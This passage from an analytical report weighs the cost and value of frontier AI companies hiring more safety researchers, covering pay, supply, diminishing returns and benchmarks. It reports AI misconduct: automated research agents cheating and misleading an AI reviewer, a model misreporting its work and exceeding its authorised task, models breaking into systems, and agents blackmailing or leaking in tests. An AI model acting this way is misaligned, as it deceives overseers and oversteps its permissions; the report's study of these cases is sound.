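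Larkfield also has 680 other researchers, many of whom could do safety work. Giving them the same $100,000 raise would add $68 million and bring the total to $152 million, two and a half times the original estimate. Most of the additional money would go to people who make models more capable.

This is probably close to a worst case. The rise in pay depends on how many people would enter safety research for a given increase, and there doesn't seem to be a good measurement of that. If each 1 percent rise in pay attracted 1 percent more researchers, a company that added 200 people to a worldwide field of about 750 would raise pay by 27 percent. If each 1 percent rise attracted 3 percent more, pay would go up by only 9 percent. Software engineers and other AI researchers can move into safety much faster than someone can train as a physicist, so the effect may well be weaker than the one Goolsbee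 found, at least after the first year or two.

AI companies already appear to bid up each other's pay. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's best people signing bonuses of up to $100 million, and OpenAI later announced a $1.5 million bonus to retain talented staff, according to the French article on Anthropic's costs. The companies were competing for a few famous researchers, so these figures don't show what an ordinary safety researcher would cost. High pay also doesn't guarantee that people will stay. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions a researcher who left Meta after one year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

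Anthropic's listing may make it harder to keep staff with ordinary raises. Its outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on paper in June 2026, including $50.1 billion that holders could already exercise, according to IBTimes UK. The total averages more than $18 million for each of 5,300 employees, although former employees hold some of the options and early staff presumably hold most of them. A $100,000 raise would mean little to someone with that much money, but they could also afford to take a lower salary for work they think is important.

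A wage increase would hurt non-profits and universities most. A group that employs 30 researchers at $250,000 each spends $7.5 million a year on them. It has no shares to offer, so if company offers forced it to pay $350,000, it would need another $3 million a year to keep the same team. If its funders refused, it would have to let nine people go. A company that hired those nine could report them as new safety researchers, even though the field had not grown.

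### Revenue, profit and cash

A hiring commitment of 1.5 percent of revenue can take a much larger share of profit, because profit is what remains after costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue and $17.5 billion of operating expenses. Its operating loss was $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

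| What $1 billion a year is compared with | Amount at a yearly rate | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $67.8 billion | 1.5% |
| Adjusted operating profit, third quarter | $10.2 billion | 10% |
| Cash from operations, January to September | $8.8 billion | 11% |
| Operating profit, second quarter | $3.9 billion | 26% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $2.3 billion | Would make the loss 44% larger |

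The adjusted profit leaves out share-based pay and the non-cash cost of charitable donations. Nolan puts it at 15 percent of third-quarter revenue, or about $2.5 billion. This measure understates the cost of hiring because it counts only the cash part of the new researchers' pay. If Anthropic paid them in its present mix of cash and shares, $1 billion of hiring would reduce the adjusted profit by about $360 million a year.

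Neither operating profit nor revenue is quite the right figure to compare with a large commitment by Anthropic, though opponents will naturally choose the first and supporters the second. Anthropic's profit is small largely because it chooses to spend so much on research and on chips for future models, and its investors have accepted that. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations, twice the yearly cost of 1,000 researchers at $1 million each. It seems Anthropic could afford those researchers if it wanted them as much as it wants its other projects.

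Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale brought in about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. With the combined total of about $211 billion, the company could pay 1,000 researchers for two centuries even if it made no profit, provided it had no other use for the money.

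Anthropic has many other uses for the money. Sacra reports that the company has commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September. Anthropic would have to pay much of this even if its revenue fell, but it could stop hiring. Spending on more safety researchers would therefore be one of the easier costs to cut in a bad year, unless the company had bound itself to keep its promise to employ them.

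The larger compute commitments would be much harder to afford than the salaries. Raising safety to a third of research compute by buying more chips would cost $7.9 billion to $11.9 billion a year. That is 12 to 18 percent of Anthropic's revenue and about as much as its adjusted operating profit.

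## How much new research more staff would produce

Adding 1,000 people to a field of about 620 safety researchers would increase its staff by 161 percent, but its output would probably rise by much less. On mid-range assumptions about how much researchers duplicate each other's work, output would rise by 62 percent, or by 40 percent if 400 of the 1,000 already worked in the field. There are many applicants but few people to supervise them. There has also been evidence since August 2026 that AI systems can do some of this work for a few dollars an hour.

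### Where the recruits would come from

Most newcomers enter the field through fellowships, in which they spend a few months on a research project with an experienced mentor. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for AI safety work, expected about 20 research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. That is three to four times the 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's worldwide count, although some of the fellows work on policy.

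A company could not simply hire 2,000 people from these programmes, because some will go back to a degree and some appear in more than one programme's figures. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers at least 600 alumni of nine advanced fellowships, 21.5 percent of whom had done at least one other fellowship. About 80 percent still worked in AI safety, but that result is preliminary.

Far fewer people have moved from the larger programmes into full-time jobs. Kairos, which has run programmes since 2024, identified about 80 participants who later took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations (Kairos, 2026). It used strict criteria, so the true number is probably higher. But its largest programme, SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round.

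SPAR received 6,000 applications for that round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos says many of the new applications are weaker, and that strong ones are also increasing, but more slowly.

Many fellowships reportedly accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and some still leave places unfilled. Two of the best-known programmes are less selective. MATS (2026) made offers to about 120 of 2,200 applicants for its summer programme, or 5.5 percent, and SPAR's figures imply at least 8 percent. Low acceptance rates also exaggerate the share of people the field turns away, because one person can apply to several programmes. If 10,000 people each apply to five programmes with 2,000 places between them, the programmes accept 4 percent of applications but 20 percent of applicants.

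Some rejected applicants would probably have done well. In three MATS cohorts, people's applications explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in their mentors' later ratings of them. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. These ratings cover only people MATS admitted, who were already a fairly similar group. Mentors almost never chose applicants with the lowest combined scores, so nobody knows how those applicants would have performed. A company could probably hire some way down its list of applicants, though not to the bottom, before quality fell much.

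Kairos and Constellation are less optimistic and think each added researcher now brings a smaller return, especially outside the top 10 percent of research talent. If they are right and applications can't identify that 10 percent, a company may have to hire many people to find the few who will do most of the valuable work.

### Too few supervisors

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what held their organisations back. A major constraint they reported for technical groups was a shortage of senior people. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spend mainly hire people who can work with little supervision.

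Suppose a company hires 1,000 people, 800 of them junior, and each supervisor can handle four. It would need 200 supervisors, a third of McAleese's entire count. The 200 senior hires could supervise them if the company could find that many, but each one it took from a university group would leave students there without a supervisor.

Frontier developers can also draw supervisors from their capability teams. Someone who has run large training experiments for five years can supervise a newcomer's experiments without having worked on alignment, though she may not know which questions matter most. Companies already rely heavily on their own engineers to put safety methods into products, because people can't learn that work outside a frontier developer. Some larger organisations also told MATS that they had room to grow but could not get approval for more staff. A hiring pledge would help most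 at organisations like these.

Newcomers can do good work quickly when someone experienced guides them. Fellows at Anthropic discovered that one model can pass a trait to another through unrelated data. When a model that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers, a second copy of the same base model trained on those numbers also comes to prefer owls. Kairos now estimates that its most promising participants start having an impact after 5 to 9 months, rather than the one to three years it used to assume. That estimate doesn't cover its other participants, and Kairos has an interest in its programmes' success.

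### People who already work in the field

If 400 of a company's 1,000 hires come from non-profits, universities and government institutes, and nobody replaces them there, the field gains only 600.

McAleese counted 514 technical FTEs outside the four companies in his table. Losing 400 would remove almost four-fifths of them, and still nearly two-fifths even if the true total were twice his count.

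Those 400 people would keep working, and some would get more done with access to a developer's chips and unreleased models. But an evaluator who leaves the UK's AI Security Institute for OpenAI no longer checks OpenAI's models from outside, and a count of the whole field would not show that loss.

### From staff to output

Economists who study research often use a simple equation to relate staff to output:

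$$Y = B L^{\lambda}.$$

Here $Y$ is the amount of new research in a year, $L$ is the number of researchers, and $B$ is everything else that affects their productivity, such as equipment. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the output. If it is below 1, output less than doubles because researchers duplicate some of each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". For example, two teams might build nearly identical tests for deception at the same time because neither knew about the other.

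Suppose the field has 620 researchers, which is close to McAleese's 604, and a company adds 1,000 who are all new to it. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and everything else unchanged, the ratio of new output to old output is

$$\left(\frac{1{,}620}{620}\right)^{0.5} \approx 1.62,$$

a rise of 62 percent. The result depends on $\lambda$, on how many of the hires are new, and on how large the field already is.

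| Field before the hiring | New to the field, out of 1,000 hires | Rise in output if λ = 0.25 | If λ = 0.5 | If λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 1,000 | 27% | 62% | 106% |
| 620 | 600 | 18% | 40% | 66% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 16% | 35% | 58% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 7% | 15% | 24% |

The row for 1,200 uses the top of section 2's range for the size of the field. The last row is based on Kairos and Constellation's figure of "a few thousand" AI safety researchers. They presumably define the field more broadly than McAleese does, but if their definition is right, the same 1,000 hires would make a small difference.

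Each new hire in the first row adds about 38 percent as much research as the average researcher produced before if $\lambda = 0.5$, and about 66 percent if $\lambda = 0.75$. Hiring therefore looks more expensive than it did in section 5. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, adding as much research as one existing researcher produces would cost about $2.6 million at $\lambda = 0.5$ and $1.5 million at $\lambda = 0.75$.

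Doubling the field's output would take $2^{1/\lambda}$ times as many researchers. That is 2.5 times as many at $\lambda = 0.75$, four times at 0.5, and sixteen times at 0.25.

### What economists have measured

Most published estimates of $\lambda$ are below 0.5. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled many earlier studies, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) summarises their finding as "fairly strong diminishing returns to scale". In a table of earlier work in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), most of the exponents on research effort lie between 0.1 and 0.5. One set of estimates, for the mostly rich countries of the OECD, runs from 0.30 to 0.85. At $\lambda = 0.2$, adding 1,000 people to the field of 620 would raise output by only 21 percent.

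These numbers may not carry over to safety research. Many of the studies measure output by counting patents, and others use total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. A better test for deception in language models might never affect either. Many of the studies also measure input in dollars instead of people. When more funding raises researchers' pay, as Goolsbee found, a dollar buys less of their time, and the estimate of $\lambda$ is lower than it would be if the studies counted researchers.

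Some methods also mix crowding with the effect of past discoveries. The usual equation for the growth of knowledge is

$$\dot{A} = \delta A^{\phi} L^{\lambda},$$

where $A$ is the stock of ideas, $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which new ones appear, and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate $g_L$ and $\phi$ is below 1, the growth rate of $A$ settles at

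$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\, g_L.$$

One method in *Estimating Idea Production* divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. In a steady state, that ratio equals $\lambda/(1-\phi)$. If $\lambda$ and $\phi$ are both 0.5, the ratio is 1, and someone who mistook it for $\lambda$ would wrongly conclude that adding researchers doesn't reduce how much each one produces.

The estimates also come mostly from whole countries or industries over decades, whereas safety research is a small field that could grow very quickly. New people there can work on subjects that almost nobody has studied, such as the three that Delaney and colleagues found companies neglecting. The first 20 people to work on one of those subjects would be unlikely to duplicate each other's work.

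But newcomers spread unevenly, tending to go where there are already mentors, published methods and jobs, as there are in work on human feedback. A value of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.75 seems reasonable for a company that sends new staff to neglected problems, while 0.25 may be closer for one that adds them to its most popular teams.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The best-known modern test of a fast increase in research funding comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Congress doubled the NIH's budget from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. The budget then grew more slowly than the cost of doing research.

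The effect of the extra money on output is disputed. In a 2007 article in *The Scientist*, the biophysicist Frederick Sachs found no clear acceleration in the publication of American biomedical papers. This is weak evidence that the money was wasted, because it may have paid for better papers instead of more of them, and a new drug can take well over a decade to develop.

Other economists have avoided the problem of comparing periods by looking at individual grants or research areas. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra paper over five years, probably in part because many of those who missed out found other funding. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) studied research areas and found a more encouraging result, with an extra $10 million of NIH funding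 leading to 2.7 more patents by private companies.

The effect on grant applicants was clearer. In 1998 the NIH reviewed about 24,000 applications for research project grants and funded 31 percent of them. In 2006 it reviewed about 46,000 and funded 20 percent. Michael Teitelbaum argued in *Science* in 2008 that universities had built laboratories and taken on more doctoral students and junior researchers while the money was growing. Those people later needed grants of their own.

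Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen's *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) concluded that the boom and sudden slowdown in research funding had been especially hard on young scientists, and recommended steadier growth.

A budget that doubles in five years, as the NIH's did, grows by about 15 percent a year, while adding 1,000 researchers to 620 in one year would be growth of about 160 percent. The comparison is loose, because a company pays its researchers directly and can move them to other work if plans change. Fellowships are more like the NIH, because they train people whom other organisations must then employ. If companies hired heavily in 2027 and stopped in 2028, the programmes that had expanded to supply them would keep training researchers for jobs that no longer existed.

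### What more people cannot speed up

The production function holds compute fixed along with everything else, which severely limits what more staff can add to some work. Suppose the 120 safety researchers at Larkfield, the invented company from section 1, propose 100 large experiments a month but share chips that can run only 60. If the company hires another 120 researchers and buys no chips, they will together propose 200 experiments and still run 60. The new staff can help by choosing better experiments, studying the results more closely, or working on questions that small models can answer, but they can't double the output of large experiments.

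Anthropic spends an estimated several million dollars on compute for each member of its safety staff (Section 3), so this limit may be less severe there. It is probably more severe at universities and non-profits.

Outside groups also have limited access to models. They can study models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but they usually can't look inside the strongest commercial models, and they see unreleased ones only if a developer invites them. A university that hired 50 more researchers would still lack the access that an interpretability researcher gets by joining Anthropic.

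Other problems have to wait for an earlier step. To find out whether a safety method survives later training, someone has to apply the method, carry out the later training, and then test the result. Three teams can't do those steps at the same time. If a share $s$ of the work has to happen in sequence and people can divide the rest perfectly, having $n$ times as many of them speeds up the whole project by a factor of

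$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}.$$

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. If 30 percent of a project is sequential, 2.6 times as many researchers would finish it about 1.8 times as fast, and no number of researchers could finish it more than 3.3 times as fast. Safety researchers may also have to wait for a new model before they can see how it fails, and by then the company may be only weeks from releasing it.

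### Researchers at $4 an hour

AI systems could relieve the shortage of people, at least for research with a clear measure of success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten kinds of model failure: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

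For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents could also read each other's results and build on each other's code.

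The score on each benchmark is the part of the gap to perfect performance that a method closes:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that did not improve every benchmark scored zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

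Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents would have cost about $130 over that time, plus the cost of chips. The people earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

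The people were at a serious disadvantage because they submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure also favours them because it is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will score well by luck. The most striking comparison is on deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and six human ideas closed 20 percent on average. But Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human idea.

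In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best method scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Sonnet was optimizing for that same audit, while Anthropic's full training also has to address many other problems.

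The monitors found 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method for another chance at a higher score. In eight cases, the agents tried to mislead the AI reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a more determined agent might be harder to catch. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks.

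### Whether automation makes a hire worth more or less

Automation may lower the value of hiring another researcher. If a company can test 150 ideas over a weekend for a few hundred dollars of model use, it has less reason to pay $1 million a year for someone whose job is to test ideas. Human guidance also added no measurable benefit in one of the comparisons by Chen and colleagues, where 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea got similar results to 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

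Employers also expect to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, according to the MATS interviews. Researchers' shares usually vest over four years, so a company that hires a junior researcher now may still be paying her after AI agents have taken over that work.

However, the agents had a target only because people had built and checked the benchmarks. The agents also learned from human research. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one published technique, and when Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap instead of 29.4 percent. The size of this effect is uncertain because it comes from a single run. Still, an agent that depends on published methods will get further if people keep publishing new ones.

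Many safety problems have no benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes important tasks that are hard to define and hard to check. For example, agents could write a long and convincing argument that a new model is safe, based on a mistake that neither they nor their human reviewers notice. The developer would then release the model with false confidence. According to Bowkis and colleagues, this could happen even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone. More agents would produce more of these arguments, and each would need a reviewer able to find the mistake.

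Automation could also make each remaining researcher more productive. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six to run experiments and four to design the test and check the results. If agents run the experiments almost instantly, a researcher can finish two and a half times as many projects a year. She is then worth more to the company if it has enough good projects and chips. If agents later learn to do the other four weeks of work reliably, the company may hardly need her.

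For now, AI tools seem to benefit mainly experienced people. Hiring managers told MATS that senior engineers get far more from these tools because they recognise badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. The same is probably true of badly designed experiments. Automation therefore worsens the shortage of supervisors in the short run, and a company that responds by hiring no juniors will have fewer people to promote in five years.

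A company that pledges to hire 1,000 researchers over four years should probably first hire supervisors and people who can build good tests. It could keep the right to spend part of the later money on compute if agents turn out to do the experiments well, though outsiders would find that part of the pledge harder to check.

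## Whether safety research inside companies lowers the risk

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model after the company's tests showed it was more deceptive than the previous one. This is the clearest public case of safety work changing what a company releases, though it is uncertain who made the decision. Many findings don't affect releases. Companies also have little business reason to fund some kinds of safety research, and scores on about half of the common safety benchmarks that researchers checked in 2024 mostly tracked how capable a model was.

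### From a finding to a safer model

Research makes a model safer only if someone finds a way to do so, the people in charge believe the finding, and the company acts on it before the harm occurs, even though this makes the product somewhat worse in other ways.

For example, a safety researcher at Larkfield, the invented company from section 1, might find that its new coding agent sometimes reports tests as passed when it never ran them. The team that trained the agent may reply that this happens only in her artificial setup. Even if she convinces them, the fix may lower the agent's score on a benchmark that customers use to compare products. And if retraining takes six weeks and the launch is in two, Larkfield has to delay the launch or release the agent with the fault.

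The number of findings that improve a model in a year is roughly

$$R = F \times b \times a \times t,$$

where $F$ is the number of findings, $b$ the share that decision-makers believe, $a$ the share of those that the company adopts, and $t$ the share of those that it applies in time. If Larkfield's researchers make 100 findings, and the shares are 60, 50 and 50 percent, 15 of them improve a model.

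Hiring mainly raises $F$. With 62 percent more findings, section 6's mid-range estimate for the whole field, Larkfield would apply 24 instead of 15. But the same product teams would have to handle the extra findings, and if they adopted only 31 percent of the ones they believed, Larkfield would be back at 15. The formula wrongly treats all findings as equally valuable, but it shows why a company that hires researchers and changes nothing else might get little for its money.

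Safety fixes made just before a launch are often weak. A company can add safety instructions to a model's prompt the day before, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports that such instructions typically reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10 percent. In several of the benchmarks, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway, so telling them the rules was not enough. A finding that requires a change in training has to reach the training team months before the launch.

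### What companies have reason to fund

The 2024 review by Delaney and colleagues covers the first step, what companies try to find out. Section 1 grouped the review's 80 papers into four broad kinds of work, but the full list of categories shows more clearly what a company would gain or lose from each.

| Kind of research | Papers | Business reasons for or against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 31 | Makes models more helpful and less offensive |
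| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff; may help with design and regulation |
| Robustness | 10 | Lets customers use models where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators and reassure customers |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Limits on it could make agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Customers want reliable answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | Speculative, with a distant payoff |
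| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and misuse |
| Deliberately misaligned models | 1 | Could alarm the public and create legal liability |
| Safety of many interacting systems | 0 | Useful, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Could allow wider use of models; little publicity value |

Legal liability gives companies a reason not to study deliberately misaligned models. If a company builds a deceptive model to study and learns that its products could fail in the same way, a court is more likely to find it negligent after an accident. When agents from two companies cause harm together, it may be unclear which company was at fault, so neither gains much by preventing such harm. Making AI safe by design could mean giving up deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, without a well-developed alternative.

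Companies fund evaluations, but they have an incentive to design tests that their models will pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore favour outside funding for evaluations, no matter how much the companies spend on them.

The counts miss unpublished work, which may be especially common in robustness because a paper on defences can help attackers. They also miss some relevant Google DeepMind research on interacting systems, because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords. The analysis also leaves out the values of a company's staff and leaders, and those values may be why Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers.

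Delaney and colleagues predicted in their review that companies would take up control research if outsiders showed that it was promising. That prediction has held up well, since by August 2026 Anthropic was automatically monitoring its internal agents. Published research may not have shifted as much. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, mostly from machine learning conferences and similar venues. Interpretability accounts for 35 percent of them, while control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3 percent.

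That count covers the whole field and uses different categories, so it can't show a trend at the three companies. It would also miss results that a company posts only on its own website. But it suggests that academic researchers have not filled the gaps that companies leave. Academics have their own reasons to choose subjects that suit a conference paper. Automated measurements were used in 94 percent of the safety papers, while about 1 percent studied people.

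### How a safety technique became a product

RLHF is the best-known case of spillover. A language model fresh from its first stage of training only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To change this, a developer uses people's preferences to train a second model, which gives every response a score $r$, so that the predicted chance of people preferring response A to response B is

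$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If response A scores one point higher than response B, for example, people are predicted to choose A about 73 percent of the time. The developer then trains the language model to give high-scoring responses.

People tend to give insulting or dangerous responses low ratings, which helps with safety. They also prefer responses that are correct, clear and relevant, and a single score combines all these qualities. Training models on that score therefore made them both less offensive and much easier to sell.

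Whether RLHF lowered the overall risk is a matter of judgement. It probably made each model less harmful to its users, but it also helped companies earn money to spend on stronger models. Companies had good reasons to make chatbots follow instructions, so someone would probably have developed a similar method within a few years anyway. The original research therefore probably did less good and less harm than it seems to have done.

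Spillover is also one reason companies adopt safety research at all. A method that improves the product easily passes the third step in the chain, but someone has to argue for a method that only prevents rare disasters.

### Benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety benchmarks can tell the two kinds of progress apart. They took 26 chat models and their results on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and gave each model a capability score

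$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardised result on test $j$. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, chose the weights $w_j$ so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, which was 71 percent.

Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation under 0.4 as low.

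| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives responses that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Is as confident as its accuracy justifies | 0.20 |
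| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Biosecurity part of WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could improve its results on the first three by training a larger model, then present the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They say Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's designers meant that part to check ordinary question answering.

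The last two benchmarks matter more for risk, because more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. Capability gains therefore made some safety problems worse while making others look better.

It doesn't follow that half of all safety research is really capability research, because researchers use some benchmarks far more than others, and the same benchmark can be misleading in one comparison and sound in another. The Brier score, for example, measures how well a model's stated probabilities match what is true. It had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy across different chat models, because a model that answers more questions correctly gets a better score even if its estimates of its own uncertainty are no better. But when a researcher compares two ways of adjusting one model's confidence, the model's underlying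 ability stays the same, so the Brier score can show which works better.

Ren and colleagues go too far when they treat work on overseeing very capable models as mostly repackaged capability research. Their evidence is that models' scores on two question sets used in such work, GPQA and QuALITY, correlate with capability at 0.78 and 0.89. But researchers can use hard questions like these to test whether a person with an AI assistant can spot a wrong answer, and a model's own score is weak evidence of that.

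Anyone counting safety work can ask whether a result would have improved anyway as models grew. If so, the company probably needs fewer safety staff working on it. An auditor at Larkfield could require each team to compare the same model with and without the team's new method, and to report changes in general ability alongside the safety result.

### Tests of agents in 2026

The chat models in that study are now old, and many newer benchmarks test agents that take actions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The safest models often differed from one benchmark to another. Llama-3.1-8B came first of 18 models at not completing harmful tasks, but last at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless.

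One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what agents did and say which were unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its warnings are right. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

A program that labels every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69 on R-Judge, because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A manager acting in good faith could therefore choose the wrong model by relying on that score alone.

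Wang and colleagues also found that models with more general knowledge completed more ordinary tasks (correlation 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44). When the group grew to 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, though it is unclear from the data whether the change was real. The review of 40 benchmarks likewise found preliminary evidence that more capable agents can misbehave more or be easier to attack.

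Among the seven developers with at least three models each, differences between developers also accounted for about 34 percent of the variation in rankings on blackmail and leaks, and 57 percent on resisting jailbreaks, after adjusting for general knowledge. This is some of the better evidence that what happens inside a company matters, since models with similar knowledge behaved differently depending on who made them. Safety research may be one reason, but so may training data or a policy of refusing more requests. The study is a small exploratory preprint, and Wang and colleagues make no causal claim.

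### Whether joining a safety team does net harm

Some people in the AI safety field argue that researchers who are worried about AI shouldn't work for frontier developers. They say a company can point to its safety team when regulators ask whether it needs stricter rules, or when idealistic engineers ask whether they should join, and that some of those engineers then help build stronger models. They also say the safety team is too small to keep up and can only patch what everyone else has built. In their view, real safety work would restrict what a system is for and who may use it, as makers of other dangerous machines do, but company leaders want systems that everyone can use for everything.

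Delaney and colleagues list reputation among companies' incentives for safety research, because a good reputation helps them attract customers and talented staff. A safety team can improve a company's reputation even if the company ignores the team's findings.

The usual reply is that if the worried people stayed away, the company would still have its chips and customers, and it would fill the jobs with people who worried less or leave them empty. Only insiders can study a model before its release, see how it fails in use, and argue for a delay while there is still time. They also talk to the people who build the models, record warnings that leaders ignored, and can become whistleblowers if the company acts recklessly.

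Critics answer that insiders rarely use this power, because they can always find a reason to wait for a better moment and because competition tends to turn a company's internal politics against safety. For example, members of OpenAI's Superalignment team spoke to the press about not receiving the compute they were promised only after the team was disbanded, and they did so anonymously.

The argument seems stronger against some hires than others. One more researcher adds hardly any credibility to a company that already has a hundred, but can do nearly a full person's work. A famous scientist or an announcement of 1,000 new safety jobs adds much more credibility. The company gets good publicity from such an announcement immediately, but the research comes later or not at all.

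### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but cancelled the launch over safety concerns. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in tests, the model didn't always report accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. The model also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

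Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". The new model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but Jain judged this didn't make up for its other behaviour.

In this case, all four steps in the chain seem to have worked. Researchers flagged the behaviour, OpenAI's leaders believed them, the company gave up a launch, and it did so before customers had the model. Outsiders could not have found the problem on their own because they had no access to the model. The case is hard to reconcile with the view that safety teams are only for show.

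It is weaker evidence that safety staff have much power of their own. The press accounts all rely on one Wall Street Journal report, and they describe Jain as explaining the decision, not making it. Since July, OpenAI models had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and another had accessed Australia's health system database. After those incidents, releasing an agent known to exceed its instructions would have been a commercial risk as well as a safety risk.

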